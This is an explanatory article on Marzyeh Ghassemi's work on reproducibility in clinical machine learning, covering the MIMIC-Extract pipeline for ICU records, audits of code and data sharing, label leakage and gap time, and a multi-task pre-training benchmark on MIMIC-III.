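# Marzyeh Ghassemi's work on open health-record data pipelines and pre-training benchmarks

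## Hospital data and the reproducibility problem before 2020

Marzyeh Ghassemi is an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on machine learning models that use patient data to predict, for example, who is likely to die in hospital. She co-wrote two shared tools for research on hospital records. MIMIC-Extract (2020) is open code that turns a public intensive care database into hourly tables. Shirly Wang and Matthew McDermott were its joint first authors. McDermott also led a 2021 benchmark that tests whether a model trained on many prediction problems can learn a new one from few patients. Ghassemi won the 2023 MIT Prize for Open Data, according to her research group, Healthy ML.

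Researchers often could not reproduce one another's studies of hospital records, even with access to the same data. This problem was well documented by 2020, and both tools respond to it.

### What an intensive care record contains

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital record of a patient's measurements, treatments and outcomes. Records from intensive care units (ICUs) are unusually detailed. Nurses verify heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate about once an hour. Laboratories add blood chemistry, staff log drugs, fluids and procedures such as dialysis, and doctors write free-text notes. The record also includes billing codes and, if the patient died, the date of death. Hospitals collect this data for treatment and billing, so its form suits those purposes better than it suits research.

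The best-known public collection of such records is MIMIC-III, described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016). The team removed names, true dates and other identifying details before releasing it. It covers ICU stays at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2001 and 2012. The database has 26 linked tables and averages 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission. Each charted row has a code, the ItemID, for the kind of measurement, and a separate dictionary table names each code's measurement. The hospital used two bedside software systems over those years. The MIMIC team merged most of their output but kept fluid intake in separate tables because the two systems structured it too differently.

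The team deliberately changed little else, so the database stays close to the raw hospital data and users have to clean it themselves. For example, they have to deal with patients over 89 who appear to be more than 300 years old, because the team shifted their dates of birth to hide their true ages. A researcher who misses this in the documentation may train a model on the false ages.

MIMIC-III holds data on 38,597 adult patients, 49,785 adult hospital admissions and 53,423 adult ICU stays. The table of patient characteristics in the database's own paper makes clear that the last figure counts stays, although the paper's text describes it as a count of hospital admissions. The figure is also easy to mistake for the number of patients, which it exceeds by 38% because some patients had several stays.

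A second database, eICU, covers many hospitals, whereas MIMIC-III comes from a single hospital in Boston. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*. They drew the data from a remote-monitoring service that Philips runs for hospitals across the United States. The database contains 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The Boston hospital did not take part in the service, so the two databases do not overlap, and a researcher can develop a model on one and test it on the other. Recording in eICU varies between hospitals. Only 152 of the 208 have any entries in the table of drug infusions, and many have none for microbiology.

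To get access to either database, a researcher completes a course on protecting human research participants and signs a data use agreement. The MIMIC-III agreement forbids attempts to identify patients. Approval for MIMIC-III took at least a week in 2016. The researcher then receives raw tables, with no ready-made dataset for any particular question.

### Why the same data give different results

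Two teams using MIMIC-III to predict which patients will die could prepare the data differently. Each must first choose a cohort, the set of patients or stays to include. They might limit it to adults but set the minimum age at 15, 16 or 18, and they might include every ICU stay or only each patient's first. They then have to reconcile units, since one row may give a weight in pounds and another in kilograms. When nobody measured a patient's blood lactate in a given hour, one team may carry the last value forward while the other fills in an average. They must also decide whether to predict death in the hospital, within 30 days of discharge, or within a year. Most of these choices are defensible, but few papers have room to list them all.

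In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tried to rebuild the samples for 38 experiments from 28 published studies, using only the published descriptions. The studies had all predicted death using MIMIC-III or its smaller predecessor, MIMIC-II. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt sample was at least 25% larger or smaller than the reported one. It was usually larger, which suggests that the original authors had excluded patients under rules they did not write down.

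The widest gap was in a 2015 study with Ghassemi as first author, which reported 10,202 patients. Its written criteria (adults with more than six clinical notes and more than 100 words across them) produced 21,969. One of the closest matches, 10,696 patients against a reported 10,066, came from a study whose cohort was fully described in a doctoral thesis. Outcomes also differed. In one 2016 study, 12% of patients died within a year of discharge, compared with 25% in the rebuilt sample. Johnson and his co-authors suspected that the original team had excluded patients who died in the hospital. That would have been sensible for the study's question, but they could not find the rule in the text.

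They also trained two standard models on each rebuilt sample: logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They scored both by AUROC, the usual measure in this field. AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. On the scale used here, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With no tuning, logistic regression equalled or beat the best published model in 64% of cases, and gradient boosting did so in 82%.

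The samples differed too often for the comparison to show that much of the elaborate modelling had added nothing. Four of the experiments allow a fairer comparison because they all used a fixed set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition, so no cohort had to be rebuilt. Their published scores ranged from 81.8 to 86.0. Gradient boosting scored 84.6 and beat three of the four, one of them narrowly, while logistic regression scored 82.7 and beat one. Four experiments are too few to settle much, but they hint that some of logistic regression's success in the other experiments came from differences in the data.

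Johnson and colleagues wanted to know whether a reader could reproduce a study from the paper, so they did not contact the original authors, who could presumably have filled many of the gaps. Open code would have answered most of the questions directly, but only 3 of the 28 studies had it.

### Three levels of replicability, and two audits

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019) covered more than mortality prediction on MIMIC, which is a small part of the field. McDermott and Wang contributed equally, and Ghassemi, then at the University of Toronto, was a co-author. The team annotated over 300 papers by hand, more than 100 of them on health and the rest on computer vision, language processing and general machine learning.

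The audit separates three levels of replicability. Technical replicability means getting the exact published result under identical conditions. If a second team runs the original code on the same MIMIC-III stays, it should get the same AUROC. This requires access to the data and working code.

A finding is statistically replicable if it still holds after a change that should not affect it. For example, a new model that outperforms an old one should still do so when patients are randomly reassigned between the training and test sets. Authors can give readers some idea of this by reporting the variance of their results over several such splits. The choice of split has mattered in image recognition, where models that scored well on the public test set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, did consistently worse on other random splits of the same collection.

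Conceptual replicability means that a finding holds in all the settings it is claimed to cover. A model claimed to predict death in intensive care in general should work in the eICU hospitals as well as in Boston. Broader claims are harder to replicate in this sense, and a model can pass the other two tests while depending on some quirk of one hospital's records.

*Reproducibility in machine learning for health research* (McDermott, Wang and colleagues, 2021) later expanded the audit to 511 conference papers from 2017 to 2019. The table shows the approximate share of papers that met each condition in the two versions of the audit.

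| Condition | Health, 2019 audit | Health, 2021 audit | Vision, 2019 audit | Vision, 2021 audit | Language, 2019 audit | Language, 2021 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code released | 13% | 21% | 37% | 39% | 50% | 48% |
| Public data used | 51% | 55% | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Variance reported | 38% | 44% | 17% | 21% | 33% | 32% |
| Several datasets used | 19% | 23% | 83% | 80% | 66% | 58% |

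Privacy largely explains why health researchers used less public data. It is a much weaker explanation for the missing code, which rarely contains patient information. Health researchers were better than those in the other fields at reporting variance, although the 2019 audit reported this finding with caution. With so little code and data available, nobody could check whether the reported variances were accurate.

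The apparent rise in code release from 13% to 21% is not good evidence of improvement, because the 2021 version draws on a larger sample from overlapping years and the difference may only reflect which papers it includes. The 23% in the last row is the share of papers that used more than one dataset. *A critical moment in machine learning in medicine* (Ciobanu-Caraus, Aicher and colleagues, 2024) repeated it as the share with "multi-institutional datasets", but a study of eICU alone would cover 208 hospitals and still count as using one dataset.

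Ghassemi told IEEE Spectrum in March 2021 that a patient could come to harm if a doctor relies on a tool that performs worse in practice than its developers reported.

### Where the rates stand in 2026

Two recent audits suggest that sharing has increased slowly from a low level. Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, examined 3,967 clinical prediction studies that cited TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI, the standard reporting guidelines for such models. They screened the articles with a language model and checked the results against 500 articles that two reviewers annotated by hand. Authors shared code for 12.2% of the studies overall and for 15.8% of those from 2025.

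These figures do not show a decline from the 21% in the 2021 audit, because that audit sampled machine learning conferences, whereas Sounack and colleagues sampled medical journals, where sharing code is less customary. The quality of the shared code is arguably more worrying than the low rate of sharing. Of the 380 code repositories they could examine, 37.6% listed the other software the code needs to run, 21.6% gave the versions, and 3.9% included tests. Much of this code would be hard for another team to run and harder still to adapt.

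In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) examined 528 papers from specialist conferences and 2,082 from the medical literature, all from between 2018 and 2024. They found that 74% relied on private data or came without code. Code sharing had grown at the conferences but stayed below 20% in the medical literature, and it was least common in work on EHRs. The 74% is probably too high. The team searched the papers for links to code and the names of well-known datasets, and when they checked 30 papers by hand, half used public data, whereas the search had found a third. Both methods put code sharing at 23%, though a link doesn't guarantee that the code works.

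### What Ghassemi and her co-authors asked for

The 2019 audit ends with eight recommendations, which the 2021 version keeps with small changes. The authors asked hospitals and other data providers for pooled, anonymous collections like MIMIC and eICU, more data spanning several institutions, and more data from people who had agreed in advance to take part in research. They asked fellow researchers for stricter statistics and better ways to protect privacy, including synthetic records that would let others run a study's full code when the real data had to stay private. They also wanted wider use of common data standards, which existed but had seen little adoption in machine learning.

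Medical journals increasingly expect researchers to register an observational study's plan before they begin. The audit team thought this impractical for machine learning, where model development is exploratory, and tentatively suggested alternatives such as periodically changing the official split between training and test data.

They asked journals and conferences to require code and to insist that authors report variance and explain how they tuned their models. Ghassemi had already tried a version of this as an editor. *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine* (Celi, Citi and colleagues, 2019), an editorial she co-wrote, set out the rules for a collection that had attracted over 100 submissions. Authors had to make their code open except in exceptional circumstances, which did not include protecting intellectual property. The code needed a licence, instructions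 for users and a permanently archived version. Authors who could not release their data were to supply a synthetic or sample dataset.

Authors were fairly willing to share. Several who had first offered data "available upon request" replaced the phrase with a link to a public repository once the editors asked. But the editors did not run any of the code, and they did not expect referees, who were already overstretched, to review it. The collection therefore shows that editors can get code released, but not whether the code reproduced the published results.

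Later evidence supports asking researchers to share their code. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (2025) describes a drive at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that raised code sharing from below 50% to nearly 75% in a year. Sounack and colleagues found that code sharing was more common at journals that discuss code in their instructions to authors, though the code was not consistently better organised.

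According to the editorial, researchers hold back from sharing code because "effort outweighs reward": tidying code and answering questions about it takes time, and someone may find a bug. Requirements to share discourage researchers from withholding code. The other approach is to reduce the work by giving researchers common code, so that each team no longer has to write its own. By 2016, the MIMIC team had opened a public repository of such code, starting with severity scores and the duration of treatments such as mechanical ventilation. MIMIC-Extract applied the same idea to the hourly measurements that prediction models use.

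## MIMIC-Extract, 2019–2020: from raw records to hourly tables

Wang, McDermott and four colleagues, including Ghassemi, first described the pipeline in *MIMIC-Extract* (2019) and released its code. The final paper appeared in April 2020 at the ACM Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning.

### How the pipeline works

The code starts by selecting patients over 15 whose first ICU stay lasted between 12 hours and 10 days. It uses only that stay, so nobody can appear in both the training and the test data. These default criteria give 34,472 patients, of whom 41% were over 70 and 81% came in as emergencies.

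Heart rate can illustrate the later steps. Suppose a nurse verified a heart rate of 88 early in the third hour of a stay in 2005, and another of 92 later in the same hour. The hospital's software at the time, CareVue, stored both under ItemID 211. In 2008 the hospital switched to MetaVision, which stored heart rates under ItemID 220045. A model that reads raw ItemIDs gets no indication that both codes refer to the same measurement.

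The code converts measurements to standard units, such as kilograms for weight and degrees Celsius for temperature. It then treats any value outside a wide set of limits as missing. If a value is within those limits but outside a narrower range that is physiologically possible, the code replaces it with the nearest valid value. In the default cohort, it replaced 35,251 values (0.05%) and treated 5,402 (0.008%) as missing.

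These counts understate the errors in the data because many variables have no limits, including the volume of air in a ventilated patient's unaided breaths. Under its MetaVision code, that volume averages 532 millilitres with a standard deviation of 3,356, which suggests that some very wrong values got through.

Next, the code averages the readings within each hour, so 88 and 92 become 90. One output table also keeps the number of readings and their standard deviation. The code then merges ItemIDs for the same measurement into clinical aggregates, using a list the team compiled by hand with advice from clinicians. This reduces 269 raw features to 104 aggregates. For example, ItemIDs 211 and 220045 both become "heart rate". In the default cohort, the first has a value for 52% of patient-hours and the second for 38%, while the merged variable has one for 90%.

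Some of the groupings are debatable. The glucose aggregate combines finger-stick readings, which average 150 milligrams per decilitre, with laboratory and other readings, including a serum measurement that averages 136. Nurses may use finger sticks more often on patients with diabetes, but a model that receives only the merged value has no information about which test produced it. The list has separate entries for "lactate" and "lactic acid", although hospitals generally use the two names for the same blood test.

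A separate table has hourly on/off signals for mechanical ventilation, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and two types of rapid fluid infusion. If the database has no record of a treatment in an hour, the code enters a zero, so a treatment that staff failed to record looks the same as one they did not give. Another table holds fixed facts about each patient, such as sex, type of admission and whether the patient died. It keeps the false age of 300 for patients over 89.

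### What happened when the hospital changed its software

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, including Ghassemi, tested whether merging ItemIDs makes predictions more reliable over time. Their team overlapped heavily with the MIMIC-Extract team. They used an early version of the MIMIC-Extract code that merged 181 ItemIDs into 68 aggregates, so they did not test the final list of 104.

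The public version of MIMIC-III cannot support such a test because the MIMIC team shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount, so users cannot tell which patients came first. Nestor and colleagues obtained restricted access to the true year of each stay. They selected 21,877 first ICU stays of at least 36 hours and used the first 24 hours of each to predict death in the ICU and stays longer than three days. For each year from 2003 onwards, they trained models on all the earlier years and tested them on that year, as if a hospital were retraining its model annually.

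The table shows how many points, on a 0–100 scale, each model's AUROC fell between 2003 and its worst later year. The two recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU-D, process the hours in sequence, and GRU-D also has built-in handling of missing values.

| Model | Death, raw ItemIDs | Death, clinical aggregates | Long stay, raw ItemIDs | Long stay, clinical aggregates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 | 1 | 11 | no fall |
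| Random forest | 29 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| LSTM | 22 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| GRU-D | 18 | 7 | 1 | no fall |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the largest drop, 0.29 on the 0–1 scale that Nestor and colleagues use. Scores fell sharply when the software changed in 2008. A model trained on raw data from 2001 to 2007 had learned to use the column for ItemID 211, which held heart rates. For patients recorded in MetaVision, that column was empty, and the heart rates were in a column that had been empty throughout training. With clinical aggregates, the heart rate stayed in the same column.

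Randomly shuffling the data hides this problem. If researchers mix all the years before splitting the data, the training set contains patients from both software systems, so the model learns to use both columns. The test then doesn't measure how well the model would work in a hospital that has just changed its software. On raw data, the random forest scored 82 when the years were shuffled but averaged 76 when tested year by year. With clinical aggregates, the scores were 86 and 85.

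The comparison is imperfect because the shuffled models were trained on data from every period, while the others were trained only on earlier years. Lack of data probably explains little of the difference for the random forest, since its scores with aggregates stayed steady as the training set grew tenfold. Merging did not solve the problem for every model. With clinical aggregates, the LSTM scored 84 on shuffled data but averaged only 77 over the true years, a wider gap than on raw data.

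Nestor and colleagues also tried two automatic alternatives. One compressed the raw features into 68 numbers by a standard statistical method, and the other grouped ItemIDs by matching their names to a medical vocabulary. Neither held up as well as the handmade groups. This is good evidence for merging ItemIDs by hand, at least at this hospital, but a hospital with different codes would need its own list. Later tools such as FIDDLE were designed to automate more of the work.

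### Gap time and the prediction tasks

Wang and colleagues also objected to how other researchers had set up their prediction tasks. A common design comes from *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019). The model uses data from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay to predict whether the patient will die in the hospital. Every patient who stayed at least 48 hours is eligible.

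Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient who dies at hour 48.5. By hour 48, the staff would probably have begun aggressive last-minute treatment, which would show in the data. The model could then predict the death correctly by detecting what the doctors already knew. This is label leakage, in which the input contains information about the outcome. The prediction would also be of little use, because half an hour may be too short to assemble a team or fetch a drug.

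Their remedy is gap time, a period between the last input and the predicted event from which the model receives no data. MIMIC-Extract's tasks for predicting death and long stays use the first 24 hours of data and include only patients with at least 30 hours, so no included patient dies or leaves the ICU in the six hours after the input ends. The patient in the example would still be in the dataset, but the model would receive no data from the last 24 hours of the patient's life.

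Such leakage can still occur despite the gap, although Wang and colleagues wrote that the gap ensures it does not. A patient who dies at hour 31 may already be receiving last-resort treatment at hour 24. A longer gap, such as the 12 hours Nestor and colleagues used, lowers this risk. But it also excludes more of the patients who die early, for whom a warning may matter most.

Minimum-stay requirements can exclude many patients. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) applies the 48-hour rule to MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The rule removed 34,224 of 65,366 first adult stays, including 1,994 that ended with a death in the ICU before hour 48. The study kept stays that ended at exactly 48 hours, so it had no gap.

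*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) also follows the older design, making its predictions at hour 48. *Predicting ICU In-Hospital Mortality Using Adaptive Transformer Layer Fusion* (2025) introduces a benchmark with automated checks that no data from after hour 24 reaches the model. These checks catch leakage from after the cutoff, but they would miss a case like the patient at hour 48.5, where the revealing data come before it.

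MIMIC-Extract's other tasks concern treatment. The model takes six hours of data, skips the next six, and predicts whether a treatment will start, stop, stay on or stay off in the four hours after that. If the input covers hours 10 to 16, for example, the prediction covers hours 22 to 26. The input window then slides forward, so one stay yields many predictions. Wang and colleagues ran the task for ventilation and for vasopressors. They considered it more useful than predicting death because it concerns a decision that the staff have to make.

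### What the first experiments found

Wang and colleagues reported model scores to demonstrate the pipeline, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. For predicting death in the hospital, logistic regression had an AUROC of 85.6, the random forest 86.7 and GRU-D 87.6. The differences are small, and Wang's team reported no variance, although the 2019 audit by several of the same people had asked researchers to do so. They also tried fewer settings for GRU-D because it took longer to train, which may have lowered its score.

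The results for stays of more than seven days show why accuracy can mislead. The random forest had the highest accuracy of the three models, 92.3%, but its F1 score was 0.0. F1 combines the proportion of patients flagged by the model who do have a long stay with the proportion of long-stay patients it flags. A score of zero means that the model correctly identified essentially none of the long-stay patients. Only about 8% of patients stayed that long, so a model that predicted a short stay for everyone would have been right about 92% of the time.

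The random forest still had the best AUROC on this task, 76.4. It ranked patients by risk reasonably well, but almost none of those with long stays reached the cutoff for a positive prediction. A lower cutoff would have flagged more of them but also produced more false alarms. The default cohort excludes stays of more than 10 days, so the "long" stays in this task lasted only 7 to 10 days.

The models were much worse at predicting that a treatment would start than that it would continue. The table shows the AUROC for each kind of start. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, detects short patterns in the data.

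| Model | Ventilation starts | Vasopressors start |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87.1 | 71.6 |
| Logistic regression | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| CNN | 72.2 | 69.4 |
| LSTM | 70.1 | 71.9 |

All four models scored above 98 at recognising that a treatment would stay on or stay off, so an average over the four outcomes obscures weaker results. The CNN averaged 90.8 for ventilation but scored only 72.2 for starts, arguably the cases where a warning would help most.

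The random forest's lead of about 15 points in predicting the start of ventilation surprised Wang and colleagues. It is weak evidence that random forests suit this problem better than neural networks, because they tuned the random forest and logistic regression for the new data but copied the settings for the two neural networks from an earlier study. The LSTM was also slightly ahead of the random forest for vasopressors.

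### Two other pipelines for the same database

Harutyunyan and colleagues had already released a pipeline for MIMIC-III, and so had Purushotham, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets*. The MIMIC-Extract paper compares its own pipeline with both. Its authors had an interest in the outcome, but readers can check much of the comparison against the other two papers.

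| | MIMIC-Extract | Harutyunyan and colleagues | Purushotham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 34,472 patients over 15, first ICU stay only | 33,798 patients aged 18 or over, with 42,276 ICU stays | 35,627 first admissions of patients over 15 |
| Measurements | 104 aggregates | 17 variables | Sets of 17, 20 or 135 features |
| Main tasks | Death, long stay, start and end of treatments | Death, death within 24 hours, remaining stay, 25 conditions | Death over several periods, length of stay, 20 diagnosis groups |

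Wang and colleagues say that neither of the earlier pipelines used proper gap times. The criticism fits Harutyunyan and colleagues' 48-hour mortality task, but it is less persuasive for their hourly prediction of death within the next 24 hours, which they designed to replace the early warning scores that hospitals use to summon help. Such an alarm should sound when a patient is about to die, although an alarm in the last few minutes would be too late.

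Wang and colleagues also rejected diagnosis codes as a prediction target because the codes are used for billing and have no times attached. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledged the missing times, so they gave the model data from the entire stay and trained it to identify which conditions the patient had. Their task therefore classifies past stays rather than forecasting diagnoses.

MIMIC-Extract drew on this earlier work. Harutyunyan and colleagues had also merged ItemIDs, though for only 17 variables. Their code combined eight ItemIDs for weight, for instance, and converted pounds and ounces to kilograms. MIMIC-Extract also took its limits for implausible values from their repository, where the outlier step was switched off when Wang and colleagues checked.

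Harutyunyan's pipeline also had the advantage of a fixed test set, containing 15% of the patients. In *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data*, Bellamy, Beam and Celi (2020) reviewed benchmarks for structured medical data and identified one that let them compare published models directly. It had the same four tasks as Harutyunyan's. They found that deep recurrent networks beat logistic regression on only some of these tasks.

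The sharpest disagreement was with Purushotham and colleagues, who concluded that deep learning models do not need rule-based data cleaning. They compared how well their own neural network and Super Learner, a weighted combination of simpler models, predicted death in the hospital from 24 hours of data. With 17 cleaned features, both had an AUROC of about 87. With 20 raw features covering the same measurements, the neural network stayed at 87 and Super Learner fell to 84. With 135 raw features, the neural network reached 94 and Super Learner 87.

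These results suggest that the network could work with uncleaned data, and that most of its improvement came from having more features. They do not show that it would still work after a change of software. Purushotham and colleagues split the patients without regard to the year of care, so their tests could not detect the failures that Nestor and colleagues found. When they repeated the experiment on CareVue patients alone, the network kept its lead (92 against 86), so the lead did not depend on mixing the two systems. But they did not test whether a network trained on one system would work on the other.

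The larger feature set also drew on prescriptions, which MIMIC-Extract leaves out. MIMIC-III records the drugs doctors ordered, which patients may not have received. Wang and colleagues feared that a model trained on these orders would learn misleading associations.

### Limits and adjustable settings

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that, besides prescriptions, their design omits doctors' notes and some laboratory tests and treatments. Hourly averaging also loses detail. A heart rate that swings between 60 and 120 within an hour can have the same average as one that stays at 90, although the standard deviation in the fuller table would show the difference. The handmade groups need more work whenever someone adds a measurement, and the code was written for one hospital's database.

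MIMIC-Extract was designed to be easy to change. A user can adjust simple settings for the minimum age, the permitted length of stay and the share of missing values allowed, and can turn off the merging of ItemIDs. The ItemID groups and the limits for implausible values are in separate files that a researcher can edit without touching the main code. Adding notes or prescriptions takes more effort, because the user has to write new database queries and join the results to the existing tables.

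This flexibility makes the code useful for more questions, but it brings back some of the variation the pipeline was meant to reduce. A reader can reconstruct a team's data only if the team kept the defaults or published its settings and edited files.

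## The pre-training benchmark, 2020–2021: learning a new task from few patients

MIMIC-Extract's default tables cover enough patients to train models that predict common events such as death or a long hospital stay, but many medical questions concern far fewer people. A small hospital may have only a few hundred usable records, and even a large one may see only a handful of patients with a particular rare disease. A model trained from scratch must learn everything from those few records, even basic patterns such as how heart rate and blood pressure change when a patient gets worse.

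Pre-training may reduce this problem. Researchers first train a model on other tasks with plenty of data, then train it further on the task they care about, a step called fine-tuning. If the model has already learned general patterns, it may need only a few examples of the new task. This approach had worked well for language. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned by guessing hidden words in large amounts of text, and researchers then adapted it to many other uses.

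McDermott, Nestor and colleagues tested the idea on MIMIC-III in a 2020 preprint, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multi-task Learning and Multi-task Pre-training*. McDermott and Bret Nestor contributed equally, and Ghassemi was the last of the seven authors. In 2021 the same seven published a second version, *A comprehensive EHR timeseries pre-training benchmark*, at the conference where MIMIC-Extract had appeared. It added the eICU database and a second method of pre-training. All the scores below are from the preprint and apply only to MIMIC-III.

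### One encoder and many decoders

The model's encoder, E, compresses up to 48 hours of a patient's record, x, into a fixed-length list of numbers, E(x). Each task t has its own small decoder, Dₜ, which turns those numbers into a prediction, Dₜ(E(x)). For example, one decoder might estimate the probability that the patient will soon die and another the probability of a long stay, both from the same list.

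For each task, a loss Lₜ measures how far the prediction is from what happened. When the model trains on N tasks together, it tries to minimise the sum of their losses:

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

Every term depends on the encoder, so training favours an encoder whose output is useful for all the tasks. McDermott and colleagues compared four ways to train the model for a given task, such as predicting death:

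- Single-task training starts from scratch and uses only that task.
- Joint training uses all the tasks at once.
- Decoder-only fine-tuning starts with a model pre-trained on every task except predicting death. It then freezes the encoder and trains only a new decoder.
- Full fine-tuning starts with the same pre-trained model but updates both the encoder and the decoder.

The team left the chosen task out of pre-training to simulate a hospital using an existing model for a new task. They tried three encoders: a linear one, a transformer (the design behind BERT) and a GRU, a type of recurrent network. The GRU did best on average, and the main results are for that model.

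### The tasks and the patients

The input is 56 vital signs and laboratory measurements from MIMIC-Extract, along with its treatment records. The team sorted the prediction tasks into ten groups and left out a whole group at a time, so that a model could not train on predicting death within 48 hours when the held-out task was predicting death within 24 hours.

Three groups of tasks concern patients who are getting worse. At any point in a stay, the model predicts whether the patient will die within 24 or 48 hours, whether staff will record a do-not-resuscitate order, and whether they will record a comfort-care-only order. These events are rare. At about 98% of the time points, for example, the patient did not die within the next 24 hours. The 24-hour predictions have a gap time of only two hours, compared with six in MIMIC-Extract, so the risk of label leakage is higher.

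In another group of tasks, the model predicts whether a patient will leave the ICU soon and for which of 16 destinations, such as home or a nursing facility. The "final acuity" task uses data from the first 24 hours to predict whether the patient will die in the ICU, die elsewhere in the hospital, or be discharged to a particular destination. Other tasks cover stays of more than three days, return to the ICU within 30 days, and broad categories of diagnosis codes. Wang and colleagues had rejected diagnosis codes as a target for MIMIC-Extract. The preprint includes them but describes the task as one that might help a billing department.

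The last two groups of tasks concern the course of care. In one, the model predicted which measurements staff would take in the next hour. It also had to predict their values, but did no better than always guessing the average. The team kept value prediction in training because, to their surprise, removing it had made the model worse at other tasks in early experiments. In the other group, the model predicted the sequence of ventilation, vasopressor and fluid treatments over the rest of the stay. At each step it received the true treatments up to that point, so its score reflects how well it predicted the next change, not the whole course.

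McDermott and colleagues write that they used MIMIC-Extract's default cohort, which has 34,472 patients. Their training, tuning and test sets have 17,500, 2,188 and 2,188 patients, a total of 21,876, and they do not explain the difference. The most likely reason is a longer minimum stay. Nestor and McDermott's 2019 study of the change in hospital software required stays of at least 36 hours and had 21,877 patients. Several of the preprint's tasks also need 36 hours, 24 for the input and 12 for the gap. If that is the explanation, the team applied an exclusion rule without reporting it, a problem Johnson and colleagues had often found in other papers. The team released its code and prepared data, so other researchers could check.

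### Results with all the data

The table gives the AUROC for each group of tasks when the model could use all 17,500 training patients.

| Task | Single-task | Joint | Decoder-only fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death soon | 94.5 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| Comfort-care order | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| Do-not-resuscitate order | 88.0 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| Discharge soon | 78.8 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
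| Diagnosis codes | 71.1 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 70.9 |
| Long stay | 72.8 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Return to the ICU | 58.4 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 59.3 |
| Final acuity | 78.7 | 80.1 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| Next measurements | 71.8 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 73.5 |
| Future treatments | 89.2 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 90.1 |

Joint training scored below single-task training on seven of the ten tasks. When training on some tasks makes a model worse at another, researchers call it negative transfer. The losses here were small, and several were no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. The team found better evidence by removing one group of tasks at a time from joint training. The model's scores on the remaining tasks usually went up, and no group consistently helped the others. *Distracted Multi-task Learning*, an earlier workshop abstract by six of the seven authors, similarly reported that removing tasks often improved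 the overall results.

Negative transfer also depended on the type of model. With the linear encoder, joint training beat single-task training on everything except diagnosis codes. With the transformer, adding the next-measurement task lowered scores on discharge and long stays by about four points each. A researcher therefore can't assume that tasks that work well together in one model will do so in another.

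Full fine-tuning beat single-task training on eight of the ten tasks, but by no more than 2.2 points. Only two of the gains, for do-not-resuscitate orders and next measurements, were statistically significant. On this evidence, a hospital with thousands of labelled records would gain little from pre-training.

### Results with 175 patients

The few-shot setting is closer to the situation that motivated the work. McDermott and colleagues pre-trained the model on all the training patients as before, then used only a small share of them to train it on the new task. They trained the single-task model from scratch on the same small share. At 1%, that share was 175 patients, of whom about 13 would have died in the ICU at the cohort's average rate.

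| Task, with 1% of the data | Single-task | Decoder-only fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death soon | 68.4 | 39.6 | 89.4 |
| Comfort-care order | 50.5 | 42.0 | 75.4 |
| Do-not-resuscitate order | 54.1 | 30.7 | 76.3 |
| Discharge soon | 57.7 | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| Diagnosis codes | 53.2 | 51.1 | 56.7 |
| Long stay | 52.4 | 53.3 | 66.4 |
| Return to the ICU | 51.7 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Final acuity | 56.1 | 52.4 | 60.9 |
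| Next measurements | 50.6 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Future treatments | 63.6 | 55.5 | 58.8 |

When trained on 175 patients to predict death, a fully fine-tuned model scored 89.4 and a model trained from scratch scored 68.4. With a hundred times as many patients, the fine-tuned model scored only 5.5 points higher. The gain from pre-training was larger for comfort-care orders, at about 25 points, and gains for do-not-resuscitate orders, long stays and final acuity were also statistically significant. Pre-training did not help predict discharge, where the fine-tuned model scored 57.3 and the one trained from scratch 57.7, or returns to the ICU, where neither did much better than guessing.

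One decoder-only score, 39.6, is worse than guessing, which means the model usually ranked patients in the wrong order. The team had expected freezing the encoder to help with so little data, because the model would have less to learn and be less likely to fit the quirks of a few patients. They concluded that updating the whole model is essential.

The published settings suggest that the scores below 50 may also be due to too little training. The GRU trained on batches of 254 patients and went through the data 18 times. All 175 patients fit into one batch, so the model would be adjusted only 18 times, compared with about 1,240 times on the full data. The preprint indicates that all four kinds of training shared the same settings, though it does not specifically say that the team kept them for the small samples. If the team did, the new decoder may have stayed close to its random starting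 point.

The model trained from scratch would have had the same handicap. Part of its 21-point deficit in predicting death may therefore come from stopping training too early rather than from having only 175 patients to learn from. A fairer comparison would train that model until it stopped improving and include a well-tuned logistic regression.

The team chose their settings to maximise the average score in joint training, because tuning each task separately would have taken about ten times as long. They considered whether this could have put single-task training at a disadvantage, but noted that it beat joint training anyway and that a smaller search on one task found a negligible difference. Both points are reassuring about the full-data results, but they don't establish whether the settings were fair for the small samples.

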